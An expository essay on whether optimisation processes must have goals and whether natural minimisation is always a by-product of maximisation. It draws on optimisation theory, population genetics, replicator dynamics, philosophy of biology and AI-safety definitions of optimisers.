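# Whether optimisation processes must be goal-directed, and whether minimisation occurs without maximisation

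## The two questions and the concepts they need

Optimisation means finding, or moving towards, the best of a range of possibilities according to some measure. Engineers optimise the shape of a wing and investors optimise a portfolio. Biologists and physicists also use the word for processes that nobody plans. The introduction to the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) gives people's efforts to improve their lives, the evolution of species and the physical principle of minimum energy as examples of optimisation.

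This wide use of the word "optimisation" raises two questions. The first is whether an optimising process must have an objective, and whether having an objective amounts to pursuing a goal. The second is how minimising relates to maximising, and in particular whether anything in nature minimises except as a by-product of something that maximises.

### Three cases

A ball released at the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth, rising less each time because friction turns its motion into heat, until it stops at the bottom. Its height is then as low as it can be in the bowl, and so is its potential energy, the energy it has because of its height. It would have stopped in the same place if released from any other point on the rim.

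The second case is Darwin's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells it. Wolves differ in leg length. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more young, which tend to have long legs too. After many generations, most of the population is long-legged. The population has adapted to its surroundings without any wolf or breeder choosing longer legs.

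In the third case, a bakery has high costs, so the owner compares suppliers, ovens and shifts and picks the cheapest combination that still produces the bread customers have ordered. The owner clearly has a goal and could say what it is. The owner probably cares about costs partly because lower costs leave more profit.

If the answer to the first question is a full yes, everything that optimises has an objective, and everything with an objective pursues a goal. Anyone who says that selection optimises must then say that it has a goal. The ball becomes a difficult case, because it must either pursue the bottom of the bowl or not optimise at all. If the answer is no, one could show that a process optimises and still not know whether it pursues anything. A split answer is also possible, in which every optimising process has an objective of some kind but only some have goals.

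An affirmative answer to the second question is the side-effect claim, that whatever minimises in nature does so only as a by-product of something that maximises. The bakery fits this claim well, since it cuts costs to raise profit. The ball is harder to fit, because a defender of the claim has to name a quantity that rises while the ball settles. The usual candidate is entropy, roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out. If the claim is true, no explanation of a minimum in nature is complete without the maximiser that produces it. One clear example of something that minimises in its own right would show that the claim is false. A sceptic may reply that the question is empty, because lowering a number is the same as raising its negative.

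### Objective functions, optima and attractors

An objective function assigns each possible state or option a number that can be used to rank them. A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered, and an option that meets every constraint is called feasible. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the example of finding the cheapest healthy diet, where the objective function is the total cost of the food and the constraints require a minimum amount of each nutrient.

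Suppose a portion of oats costs 1 coin and contains 5 grams of protein, a portion of lentils costs 2 coins and contains 15 grams, and the diet must contain 60 grams. Twelve portions of oats would provide enough protein for 12 coins. Four portions of lentils would provide it for 8, and no mixture is cheaper. Without the protein requirement, the cheapest diet would be no food, so the answer depends as much on this constraint as on the objective of minimising cost.

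A global optimum is a feasible option that no other feasible option beats. A local optimum only has to be unbeaten within some distance of itself, however small. The function x³ − 3x shows the difference. At x = 1 its value is −2, lower than at any other point nearby, so x = 1 is a local minimum. But at x = −3 the value is −18, and further left it falls without limit, so there is no global minimum. The function 1/x, taken over the positive numbers, has no global minimum for a different reason. Its values get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so a process could keep lowering 1/x forever and have no end state to reach.

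The gradient of a function at a point gives the direction in which the function rises most steeply, and how steeply. With one variable, it is the slope, which for x³ − 3x is 3x² − 3. One rule for minimising the function is to step repeatedly against the slope by a tenth of its size. From x = 2, where the slope is 9, the rule leads to 1.1, then to about 1.04, and converges on the local minimum at 1. From −1.5, it leads to −1.875 and then further and further down. At exactly −1, a local maximum, the slope is zero and the rule produces no movement. A zero slope therefore shows only that a point is stationary, meaning that a small change in x makes no first-order difference to the function.

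A bowl-shaped function is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its curve never dips below the curve. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, provided that the feasible set is convex too. Suppose some feasible point were lower than a local minimum. The straight line from the minimum to that point would slope downwards, and the curve would lie on or below the line. There would then be lower points right next to the minimum, so it could not be a local minimum.

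Two further terms come from the study of how systems change. An equilibrium is a state that a system does not leave unless something disturbs it. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system moves from a surrounding range of starting points. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is in equilibrium, but the slightest push makes it roll off, and it does not return. The bottom of an upright bowl is both an equilibrium and an attractor. Neither definition involves an objective function, so whether every attractor is the optimum of something, in any sense that matters, is a separate question.

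### Problem, algorithm and process

The word "optimisation" covers three kinds of thing. An optimisation problem is the question of which feasible option has the lowest (or highest) value of the objective function. Any answer exists whether or not anyone works it out, so the diet above costs 8 coins even if nobody does the sum.

An optimisation algorithm is a procedure for solving an optimisation problem. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's account, a person states the problem and the algorithm selects the option. The same problem may have many algorithms, which differ in what they guarantee. Local methods, such as stepping downhill, can handle very large problems, but they need a starting guess and don't show how far their result is from the best one. Global methods find the best option, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

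An optimisation process happens in the world and tends to move a system towards states that rank high, or low, by some objective function, though the exact definition is disputed. A computer running an optimisation algorithm is one example. The ball in the bowl is another candidate, although nobody gave it a problem to solve and it follows no procedure. A physicist can write down a problem afterwards whose solution matches the place where the ball stopped.

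Scientists often model a system as if it were solving an optimisation problem, but a good fit implies little about whether the system solves anything. Boyd and Vandenberghe list models in which an individual maximises expected utility, an organism maximises its reproductive success, the reaction rates in a cell maximise growth, and the currents in a circuit minimise total power. They call all but the last "very crude", and add that such models often work very well. For an example of the circuit model, suppose 3 amperes divide between two parallel resistors of 1 and 2 ohms. By Ohm's law, 2 amperes flow through the first and 1 through the second, and together the resistors give off 6 watts as heat. Any other split would give off more; an equal split, for instance, would give off 6.75 watts. The currents therefore match the solution to a minimisation problem exactly, yet each depends only on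 the voltage and resistance in its own branch, and no part of the circuit compares one split with another.

### Natural selection in outline

The geneticist Richard Lewontin held in 1970 that evolution by natural selection rests on three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines. Individuals vary, the variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter. In the wolf example, selection could not favour longer legs if all the wolves had legs of the same length, and the success of long-legged wolves would not make the next generation's legs longer if leg length were not inherited. Philosophers have found cases where a population evolves by selection without meeting all three conditions, and cases where it meets them but does not evolve. A variant that breeds twice as fast can spread even if each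 parent leaves no more offspring than its rivals do, and a population with a stable mixture of types can meet all three conditions and not change.

Inherited traits depend on genes. A gene can come in different versions, called alleles, and many organisms carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in a population. Biologists often define evolution as change in these frequencies. The copies stay distinct when they combine in offspring, so sexual reproduction does not blend all variation away within a few generations, as one of Darwin's critics had argued it would.

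Fitness, in the simplest models, is the average number of successful gametes (eggs or sperm that end up in offspring) that an organism of a given type contributes to the next generation. Mean fitness is the average over the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* gives the standard formula for one gene with two alleles, A₁ and A₂, at frequencies p and q, in a large population that mates at random:

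mean fitness = p²w₁₁ + 2pq·w₁₂ + q²w₂₂

Here w₁₁, w₁₂ and w₂₂ are the fitnesses of organisms with two copies of A₁, one copy of each allele, and two copies of A₂. Suppose these are 10, 9 and 8, and both alleles start at a frequency of 50%. Mean fitness is then 9. Carriers of A₁ contribute more than their share of gametes, so in the next generation the frequency of A₁ rises to 52.8% and mean fitness rises to about 9.06. The process continues until A₁ has replaced A₂.

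Selection can also keep both alleles in the population. This happens if organisms with one copy of each allele do best, for example if the fitnesses are 8 for A₁A₁, 10 for A₁A₂ and 6 for A₂A₂. The population then moves from any mixed starting point to a state in which two thirds of the copies are A₁, and it stays there, so this state is an attractor. Mean fitness rises along the way in both examples, but these are models with constant fitnesses and a single gene, and biologists and philosophers disagree about how far the result extends.

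Even choosing a number for fitness can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which one organism has 2 offspring every year and another alternates between 1 and 3. Both average 2 a year, but if their offspring follow the same pattern, the first has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants after two years and the second has 1 × 3 = 3, so the steadier type multiplies faster. Many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to leave descendants, rather than the number an organism actually leaves. They have had trouble finding one formula that covers every case.

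Allele frequencies also change by chance, which biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares it to a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn, where a small handful is less likely than a large one to match the urn's mix of colours. In the standard model, for an allele at frequency p in a population of N organisms without selection, the expected change in frequency is zero and the variance of the change is p(1 − p)/2N. For 50 organisms and an allele at one half, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points a generation, more than the 2.8 points that selection added in the example above. For 50,000 organisms it is about 0.16 points. In small populations, chance can therefore easily hide or reverse the effect of selection, and even a new allele with a real advantage is more likely to disappear than to spread.

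### "Objective" and "minimise"

Much of the difficulty in the two questions comes from two words. One is "objective", which means a function in mathematics and an aim in ordinary speech. For the bakery owner the two coincide, because the function (total cost) expresses what the owner wants, but they can differ. Boyd and Vandenberghe treat even the search for any feasible option as an optimisation problem. Its objective function is the constant 0, so every feasible option is optimal and the function expresses no preference among them.

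Writers on evolution move from one sense to the other with little warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitness discusses whether fitter organisms are those that better solve the "design problems" of their environment, and observes that such problems are all relative to "the overarching objective of leaving more descendants". A reader can take this as a remark about the scale on which biologists compare organisms or about what organisms are trying to do. LessWrong's *Optimization*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, goes further and credits natural selection with an "implicit preference" for better replicators. The word "selection" also suggests a goal, because Darwin modelled it on the work of breeders, who do choose.

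"Minimise" can describe a result (the quantity ended up as low as it could go), a mechanism (something in the system pushes the quantity down) or an intention (someone is trying to lower it). The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* says that balls come to rest in valleys "because they seek a state of optimal potential energy". This is surely a figure of speech, but it explains a result by an intention and leaves out the mechanism, which is gravity and friction.

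In ordinary cases, the three uses do not always apply together. A baker who means to cut costs but signs a bad contract has the intention without the result. Genetic drift can produce the result without any mechanism that favours it. A new allele with no effect on survival or reproduction starts as a single copy among 2N and has only a 1 in 2N chance of ever taking over. Its frequency therefore almost always ends at zero, the lowest possible value, although its expected change at every step is zero. The philosopher Roberta Millstein argues that drift and selection can produce the same outcome, so one should distinguish them as processes, by asking whether the physical differences between organisms caused the differences in their reproduction.

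These ambiguities make it easy to confuse the two questions. Biologists can write down an objective function for selection, such as mean fitness. It is easy to move from this to saying that selection has an objective, then that it aims at fitness, and then that a wolf's sparing use of energy is a means to that aim. But the side-effect claim needs selection to be a maximiser only in the sense that its behaviour can be explained by its tendency to raise a named quantity. Someone can hold that selection is a maximiser in this sense and deny that it has a goal. In the wolf's case, the claim does require that selection tends to raise some quantity, because otherwise the sparing use of energy cannot be a by-product of raising it.

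## What makes a process an optimisation, and whether that gives it a goal

Much of the recent work on defining optimisation comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a computer program might be optimising something its makers did not intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky defines optimisation by the outcome of a process, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors by a system's internal workings, and Alex Flint by how a system changes over time.

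### Three definitions of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by how unlikely chance would be to produce an outcome as good as the actual one. The measure requires a preference ordering over all possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, divided by the total number of outcomes, is the probability that a random choice would have done as well. The "optimization power" in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of this probability.

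For example, suppose a bakery owner can choose between 1,024 combinations of suppliers, ovens and shifts. Choosing the cheapest gives 10 bits, because a random choice would do as well only one time in 1,024, and 1,024 is two to the power of ten. Choosing the fourth cheapest gives 8 bits, because four of the 1,024 combinations, or one in 256, are at least as cheap, and 256 is two to the power of eight.

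The figure depends on which options are counted. If the list also included 1,024 absurdly expensive combinations, the same choice would be worth 11 bits, although the owner would have been no cleverer. One reader of the post objected that the figure mostly reflects the size of the problem and doesn't account for how many attempts the process needed. Another noted that a low figure can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits suggests there was none.

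Any outcome comes top in some preference ordering, so Yudkowsky also needs a way to establish which ordering a system has. He sets two conditions for describing a system as an optimiser. The description must shorten the overall account of what the system does, even when that account includes the system's preferences and power. There must also be no better description that leaves preferences out. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads explains nothing further. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as a machine, without mentioning what the person wants.

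*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser by how it works internally rather than by its results. An optimiser internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function, which the system itself must explicitly represent. The algorithms that train neural networks count as optimisers because they search through possible settings of the network and improve them by a given measure. If two programs played identical chess, one by searching through possible moves and the other by looking up each move in a gigantic table, only the searching program would be an optimiser.

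*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. The system includes everything involved, so on a building site it consists of the builders, their tools, the materials and the unfinished house. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. Balls bouncing around a billiard table do not form an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system either, because a push puts it into a different orbit and nothing brings it back.

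Flint compares optimising systems by three properties:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, without changing where it is heading.
- Duality is the extent to which the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it works on, such as a robot and the vase it moves.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as good at reaching it. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells, for instance, could make it take the vase somewhere else.

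Flint acknowledges that an optimising system is very close to a system with an attractor. A review published beneath the essay argues that there is no difference, because the clause about disturbances is redundant. If a system reaches the target from every point in the basin, it will also reach it after a disturbance moves it from one point in the basin to another. This seems right, so Flint's definition depends mainly on the requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin.

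### Testing the definitions

The best-known test case comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which argues against the view that a system optimises something if that thing scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill, so on this view the cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle. Filan rejects this because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. His other example is his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make him richer. But it seems wrong to say that his liver optimises his bank balance.

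In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later showed that the same view also fails in the opposite direction, by excluding genuine optimisers whose absence would make no difference. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and a spare is ready to take over the moment it fails. Removing the first thermostat would not change the room's temperature, but it is still the device controlling that temperature.

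The three definitions all exclude the bottle cap, but they disagree about most other cases.

| | Yudkowsky | Hubinger and colleagues | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No: "rigid object" is a simpler description | No: it does not search | No: the water only stays where it was |
| Ball in a valley | Usually no: gravity and friction describe it better | No: it does not search | Yes, but weakly |
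| Tree | Depends on how well the observer can predict its growth | No, unless growth counts as a search | Yes |
| Thermostat in a room | Depends on whether the observer knows how it works | Probably not: it stores a setting but compares no options | Yes |
| Square-root program | Depends on whether the observer can follow the code | Yes, but for a weak reason | Yes |

Filan concedes that the bottle cap fails Yudkowsky's test, but he is uneasy about the reason. He thinks a program that pursues an objective badly, in ways that its code makes easy to predict, should still count as an optimiser. He considers the liver the better counterexample because it is harder to describe simply. Flint refuses to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He argues that a person who works for money is part of an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of the person, but asking whether the liver does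 the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Flint considers the ball a weak case of optimisation because it withstands few kinds of disturbance. It will still reach the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if they turn it into a cube or put a barrier in its way. If the system also includes a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree, with the ball near the weak end of the scale and the robot much further along.

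A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and if someone cuts it down it may sprout a new trunk. Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimising, not even its DNA, because each cell has its own copy and altering a few of them would hardly affect the tree. Natural selection helps to explain why there are trees, but it does not drive the growth of this one.

A thermostat is much simpler than a tree but easier to retarget. Its basin is the range of temperatures that the heater can correct, and its target is a narrow band around the setting. If the heater is strong enough, it can keep the room within that band even with a window open. Turning the dial gives the thermostat a new target, whereas giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

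Flint's program finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1 and steps downhill, as in the earlier example of x³ − 3x, but each step is only a thousandth of the slope. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so the second estimate is 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still converge on 1.41421..., whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin has limits, although Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. From −1 the program converges on the negative root, at 0 it stops at once because the slope is zero, and from 30 each step overshoots by more than the last.

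One line of this program computes (x² − 2)², but nothing else in the program uses the result. The slope has its own formula, so the program would produce the same estimates without that line. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, the program looks like a clear case of an optimiser because it contains that line, but it would be odd if deleting an unused line stopped it from being one.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* gives the example of a program that finds 1/√x by repeating a single update, y → y(1.5 − xy²/2). For x = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, it produces 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. The commenter describes this as minimising |x − 1/y²|, but this expression appears nowhere in the code.

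One can even doubt that minimising the gap is the program's objective. The gap can grow before it starts to shrink. From y = 0.8 the next value is 0.176, and the gap grows from about 2.4 to 28.3. Other functions, such as the square of the gap, have their minimum in the same place. The update is also Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, so one could equally say that the program solves 1/y² = x without minimising anything.

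The post's author argues that evolution does not meet the definition either, because nothing in an organism's environment explicitly represents fitness, although Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimisation process. After the exchange, the author was fairly confident that the explicit representation requirement needs changing. It may still describe an important class of systems, those that evaluate options against a standard, but it excludes some systems that optimise.

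### What it takes to have a goal

Biologists and philosophers have long debated what makes something goal-directed. Okasha (2022) reviews this debate in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Many participants wanted to say that organisms have goals without reviving the idea that evolution itself follows a plan. They also wanted to avoid backwards causation. For example, a salmon's arrival at the stream where it hatched cannot cause it to swim there, because the arrival comes later.

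On the mental-representation view, a system has a goal if it represents an end in its mind and acts to bring it about. This avoids the problem of backwards causation, because the intention comes before the action. The view fits a person writing an article and perhaps some animals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests of whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed. In the first, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, its behaviour is only a habit. The second test is whether the animal can learn that a different action now produces the reward. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests, but Okasha considers the second too strict a requirement.

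Behaviour that looks planned may not involve any such representation. Portia spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the terrain before they set out. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule, using the horizontal lines in their field of vision to choose which way to move at each moment.

The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a broader account, in which a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint and an evolved programme, chiefly a genetic one, guides it there. The programme exists before the process starts, so again no cause comes after its effect. This covers the salmon's journey, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen and the development of an embryo. Mayr allowed for "open" programmes, which experience can modify. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the account also covers the knee reflex,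 which does not seem to have a goal. Okasha objects that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions. Which genes are active often depends on the environment, so calling the genome a programme is at best a metaphor.

Nagel defined goal-directedness by the organisation and behaviour of the whole system. The system must have plasticity, meaning that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. It must also have persistence, meaning that it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. His example is how the human body keeps the blood at about 90% water.

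A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also seems to be plastic and persistent, so Nagel added a requirement he called orthogonality, to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. A person can lose water without their kidneys responding, but when a marble moves up the side of a bowl, a force must act on it back towards the bottom. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure.

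The biologist Daniel McShea explains plasticity and persistence by a larger field that surrounds a goal-directed entity and guides it from wherever it is. A bacterium swimming towards food, for instance, is inside a chemical gradient much bigger than itself, which still directs it if it drifts off course. The bacterium needs no inner picture of its destination. The marble is a problem for this account too, because gravity and the bowl surround it in much the same way.

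Okasha questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members have something scientifically important in common. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term "goal-directed", although they use "function" all the time. The class also includes processes as different as embryonic development, tissue healing, migration, writing articles and the operation of engines. All of these reliably reach some endpoint, but knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream.

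Okasha's remaining reason comes from psychological studies, which suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. The examples may therefore have nothing in common except that they all remind people of someone pursuing an aim. Such a bias weakens the appeal to intuition, on which both Mayr and Nagel relied in choosing their examples. It would not show that every goal is imaginary, since people could see too many goals and still be right about some.

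Okasha thinks that we cannot explain goal-directedness by behaviour alone, because the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. Behaviour also doesn't explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up. If goal-directed processes have something in common, he argues, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. This representation need not be conscious. In one simple arrangement, the system compares its actual state with the represented one and adjusts itself accordingly.

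A thermostat arguably works like this. The dial's position stands for a temperature, which the device compares with the room's. If the heater breaks, the setting is still 20 degrees, just as the salmon's destination is still the stream. It is less clear whether the account covers a tadpole's development into a frog, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent the frog, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether genes represent anything in this sense.

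### Whether an objective is a goal

The step from optimising to having a goal can be set out as an argument:

1. Every process that optimises has an objective.
2. Anything that has an objective has a goal.
3. Therefore, every process that optimises is goal-directed.

The conclusion follows only if "objective" means the same thing in both premises. If it means any function that the process in fact maximises or minimises, the first premise is true, but only because it excludes nothing. For any process, one can define a function that is 1 for what the process actually does and 0 for everything else, and the process maximises this function. Without some restriction on the function, even rocks would therefore be optimisers. The commenter on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* applies this to a trained AI model, which is the best possible model according to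 a function that gives 1 to that exact model and 0 to any other.

The commenter suspects that Hubinger and colleagues required explicit representation to prevent this, and suggests a looser requirement, that the objective be fairly easy to work out by inspecting the mechanism, without first running the whole process. The update that finds 1/√x would meet this requirement, because anyone who recognises Newton's method can tell what it is for, but the rock would not, because one can write down its function only after seeing what the rock does.

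Yudkowsky's condition about shorter descriptions is another possible fix. Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and claims that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. Recording the tosses takes 30 bits, but so does stating which sequence the mind wanted, so the claim doesn't shorten the description. If the same sequence came up ten times in a row, stating it once would replace 300 bits, and the claim would become useful unless a mechanical explanation did equally well. A reader of Filan's post proposed a similar penalty for complicated objectives. It would favour describing the liver as serving the body's health over describing it as maximising exactly what it does, because the second description would have to list all of the liver's physical effects.

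Flint's definition rules out the rock for a different reason. A rock on a beach stays in one piece, but it does not move from a large set of configurations into a small one, and it would not reassemble itself if someone broke it.

All these repairs exclude the rock, but they differ on the ball in the valley. Anyone who knows about gravity and friction can work out that the ball will lower its potential energy, so it has an objective in the commenter's sense, and it is an optimising system by Flint's definition. Yudkowsky's conditions normally exclude it. Restricting the function therefore gives the first premise some content, but the premise's scope depends on the restriction. Processes that cycle through the same states forever are a further difficulty, because they cannot keep raising any function.

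The second premise is false if "objective" is used in the commenter's sense. The ball has such an objective, but neither the mental-representation view nor Mayr's account gives it a goal, and Nagel added orthogonality to his account to exclude cases like it. Only McShea's account might include it. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation, makes this distinction in its terminology. It calls any system that moves up a given ordering of its states an "optimizing system" and treats agents as a special type, because agents are "trying" to bring about the changes and a ball rolling into a valley is not. The group's page *Order-theoretic optimization* says readers may think of the ordering as a "preference", but warns them about what they may assume of the system itself.

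There may be no distinct thing for the goal to belong to. In *Optimizer*, Dovetail argues that a system can undergo optimisation without any part of it being responsible. To test whether a region is an optimiser, it suggests comparing two states of the system that differ only in that region. If the system optimises from one state but not the other, that is good evidence that the region is an optimiser. In Flint's examples, changing the robot's memory would stop the optimisation, but changing a few cells in the tree would not.

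The reviewer of *The ground of optimization* has another reason to reject the second premise. The reviewer thinks an agent must be able to learn. It can bring about a certain outcome in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint's definition does not require this, so the reviewer thinks it would also apply to bacteria that spread an infection and to a climate in runaway warming.

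The second premise is much more plausible if an objective must be something the system represents and acts on, as the bakery owner does. But then anyone who counts the tree or the ball as optimising must reject the first premise, and the update that finds 1/√x is a counterexample even among computer programs.

Someone who accepts the definition of Hubinger and colleagues can still defend the whole argument. By that definition every optimiser represents its objective, and on an account like Okasha's, a represented end that guides behaviour comes close to being a goal. However, representing the objective function is different from representing the end state, since a program can contain (x² − 2)² without containing the square root of 2. This may not matter much, because the bakery owner can also want the cheapest combination before knowing which one it is. But this defence limits the conclusion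 to systems that search by a represented standard. Natural selection has no such representation, so it would not be an optimiser, and the argument could not show that it has a goal.

### Whether water optimises when it flows downhill

In a 2011 exchange in the LessWrong comments on *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, Tim Tyler claimed that the whole world is an optimisation process and gave water flowing downhill as an example. When another commenter asked what the water optimises, he answered, "In a word, entropy." He argued that the laws governing the individual molecules would equally allow water to flow uphill, so the explanation for its direction has to be statistical.

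The other commenter replied that a steady increase is not enough for optimisation. A country's output may grow every year without the country optimising it. In the commenter's view, Tyler had observed what happens and then supplied an objective to match.

A commenter, Perplexed, thought this criticism was fair but also applied to processes that everyone on the site called optimisation. Biologists learn which organisms are fit by counting their surviving offspring, and economists learn what people prefer by watching what they choose. Perplexed did not think this made the concepts empty, because the fitness of earlier generations helps predict the fitness of the present one.

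Perplexed nevertheless disagreed with Tyler about the water, which has an objective function and makes steady progress but lacks what Perplexed called "retargetability". If the environment changes, natural selection takes a population in a new direction by the same mechanism. A rational agent trained to have different tastes will make different choices by the same kind of reasoning. It is harder to imagine giving water a different "downhill". Perplexed allowed an exception for iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since moving the magnets would change where the balls end up.

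Tyler replied that flowing water can find the low points of any function of one or two variables, and that adding more variables would not be very difficult conceptually. He also suspected that Perplexed had invented the retargetability requirement, and asked for a reference showing that it had anything to do with optimisation.

The request for a reference is not a strong objection, because a new requirement can be a good one. The point about arbitrary functions is stronger. Water can be made to find the minimum of a chosen function just by shaping the ground to match it. This changes the water's surroundings but not the mechanism, which is also how Perplexed retargets natural selection. If a change of climate can retarget selection, it seems a new channel can retarget a stream.

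Flint's version of retargetability is stricter, since it allows only a microscopic change to the system. A robot passes this test, but a ball in a valley generally does not. The stricter test does not clearly separate selection from flowing water either. A small dose of an antibiotic can redirect selection in a flask of bacteria, but in many other cases redirecting selection takes a large change in the environment. A stream in a deep valley is almost impossible to redirect, but near a watershed a few shovelfuls of earth can change which of two valleys it runs into. Retargetability therefore depends on a system's circumstances as well as on the kind of system it is.

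Retargetability is more informative about goals if we ask what has to change to redirect the process. Redirecting a robot or a thermostat means changing a stored setting that guides the rest of the system, which is the kind of inner state Okasha proposes as the mark of a goal. Redirecting water means changing the ground, and redirecting selection means changing the conditions under which organisms survive and reproduce. Neither process contains a separate record of where it should end up.

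## Selection processes with no fixed objective: cycles and novelty search

As water runs downhill, its potential energy falls. Natural selection does not always have a quantity that changes in only one direction like this. In some populations, the success of one type creates the conditions for another to replace it, and the population can return to an earlier composition.

### When a process climbs a single function

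A gradient system always moves in the direction in which one fixed function rises (or falls) most steeply. If the function rises, it keeps rising until the system reaches a stationary point and stops. Such a system can never return to a state it has left, because the function would have to be higher on return than at departure, and it has only one value at each state. A process that cycles is therefore not a gradient system for any function.

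A process can settle without being a gradient system. The ball in the bowl overshoots the bottom and climbs the other side, so its height does not fall steadily. Its total energy, potential plus kinetic, does fall steadily as friction turns it into heat. Total energy is a Lyapunov function for the ball, meaning a function of its state that always decreases as the ball moves, whether or not the ball takes the steepest route.

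The standard model for asking whether selection climbs anything is the replicator equation. Suppose a population contains several types, where x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its fitness and mean f is the average fitness of the population. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − mean f)

A type gains share if it does better than average and loses share if it does worse. For example, a type with a share of 20% and a fitness of 3, in a population whose mean fitness is 2.5, gains share at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points per unit of time. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, derive this replicator equation from the growth of each type's numbers. Type i grows at a rate f_i per head and the whole population grows at the mean rate, so the type's share grows at a proportional rate equal to the difference. The equation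 leaves out mutation, so a type that is absent stays absent.

A type's fitness often depends on which other types are around. In the simplest model, the payoff a_ij is the effect on type i of meeting type j, and the fitness f_i is the average of these payoffs, weighted by how common each type is. The payoffs are symmetric if a_ij always equals a_ji, meaning that both types get the same payoff when they meet. This is true for alleles of one gene, because two copies in the same organism survive and reproduce together.

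With symmetric payoffs, mean fitness always rises unless all the types present are equally fit. Mean fitness is the sum of a_ij·x_i·x_j over all pairs. Both shares in each product can change, and by symmetry they contribute equally to the total, so the rate of change is twice the sum of f_i·dx_i/dt. Substituting the replicator equation gives twice the sum of x_i·f_i(f_i − mean f), which is twice the variance in fitness and therefore never negative. If each type's fitness is constant, each term contains only one share, so mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance. This is a simple form of Fisher's fundamental theorem.

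In the earlier example with fitnesses of 10, 9 and 8, when both alleles have a frequency of 50%, copies of A₁ have an average fitness of 9.5 and copies of A₂ have an average of 8.5. The variance is 0.25, so mean fitness rises at a rate of 0.5. The model with separate generations divides this rate by the mean fitness of 9, giving the rise of about 0.06 in the first generation.

Whether the population also takes the steepest route depends on how one measures the distance between two populations. Suppose three types have constant fitnesses of 3, 2 and 1 and make up 1%, 49% and 50% of the population. If a percentage point counts the same for every type, the steepest way to raise mean fitness is to replace the worst type with the best and keep the middle type's share constant. Under the replicator equation, however, the middle type gains share at 24 percentage points per unit of time and the best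 type at only 1.5, because the best type is still too rare to add many individuals.

The Shahshahani metric measures distance so that changes to rarer types count for more. It divides the square of each change in a type's share by its current share, so a change of 1 point in a type with a share of 1% counts as much as a change of 5 points in a type with a share of 25%. Harper (2018), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the general result that if the fitnesses are the slopes of some function of the shares, the replicator equation is steepest ascent of that function under this metric. For symmetric payoffs, the function is half the mean fitness.

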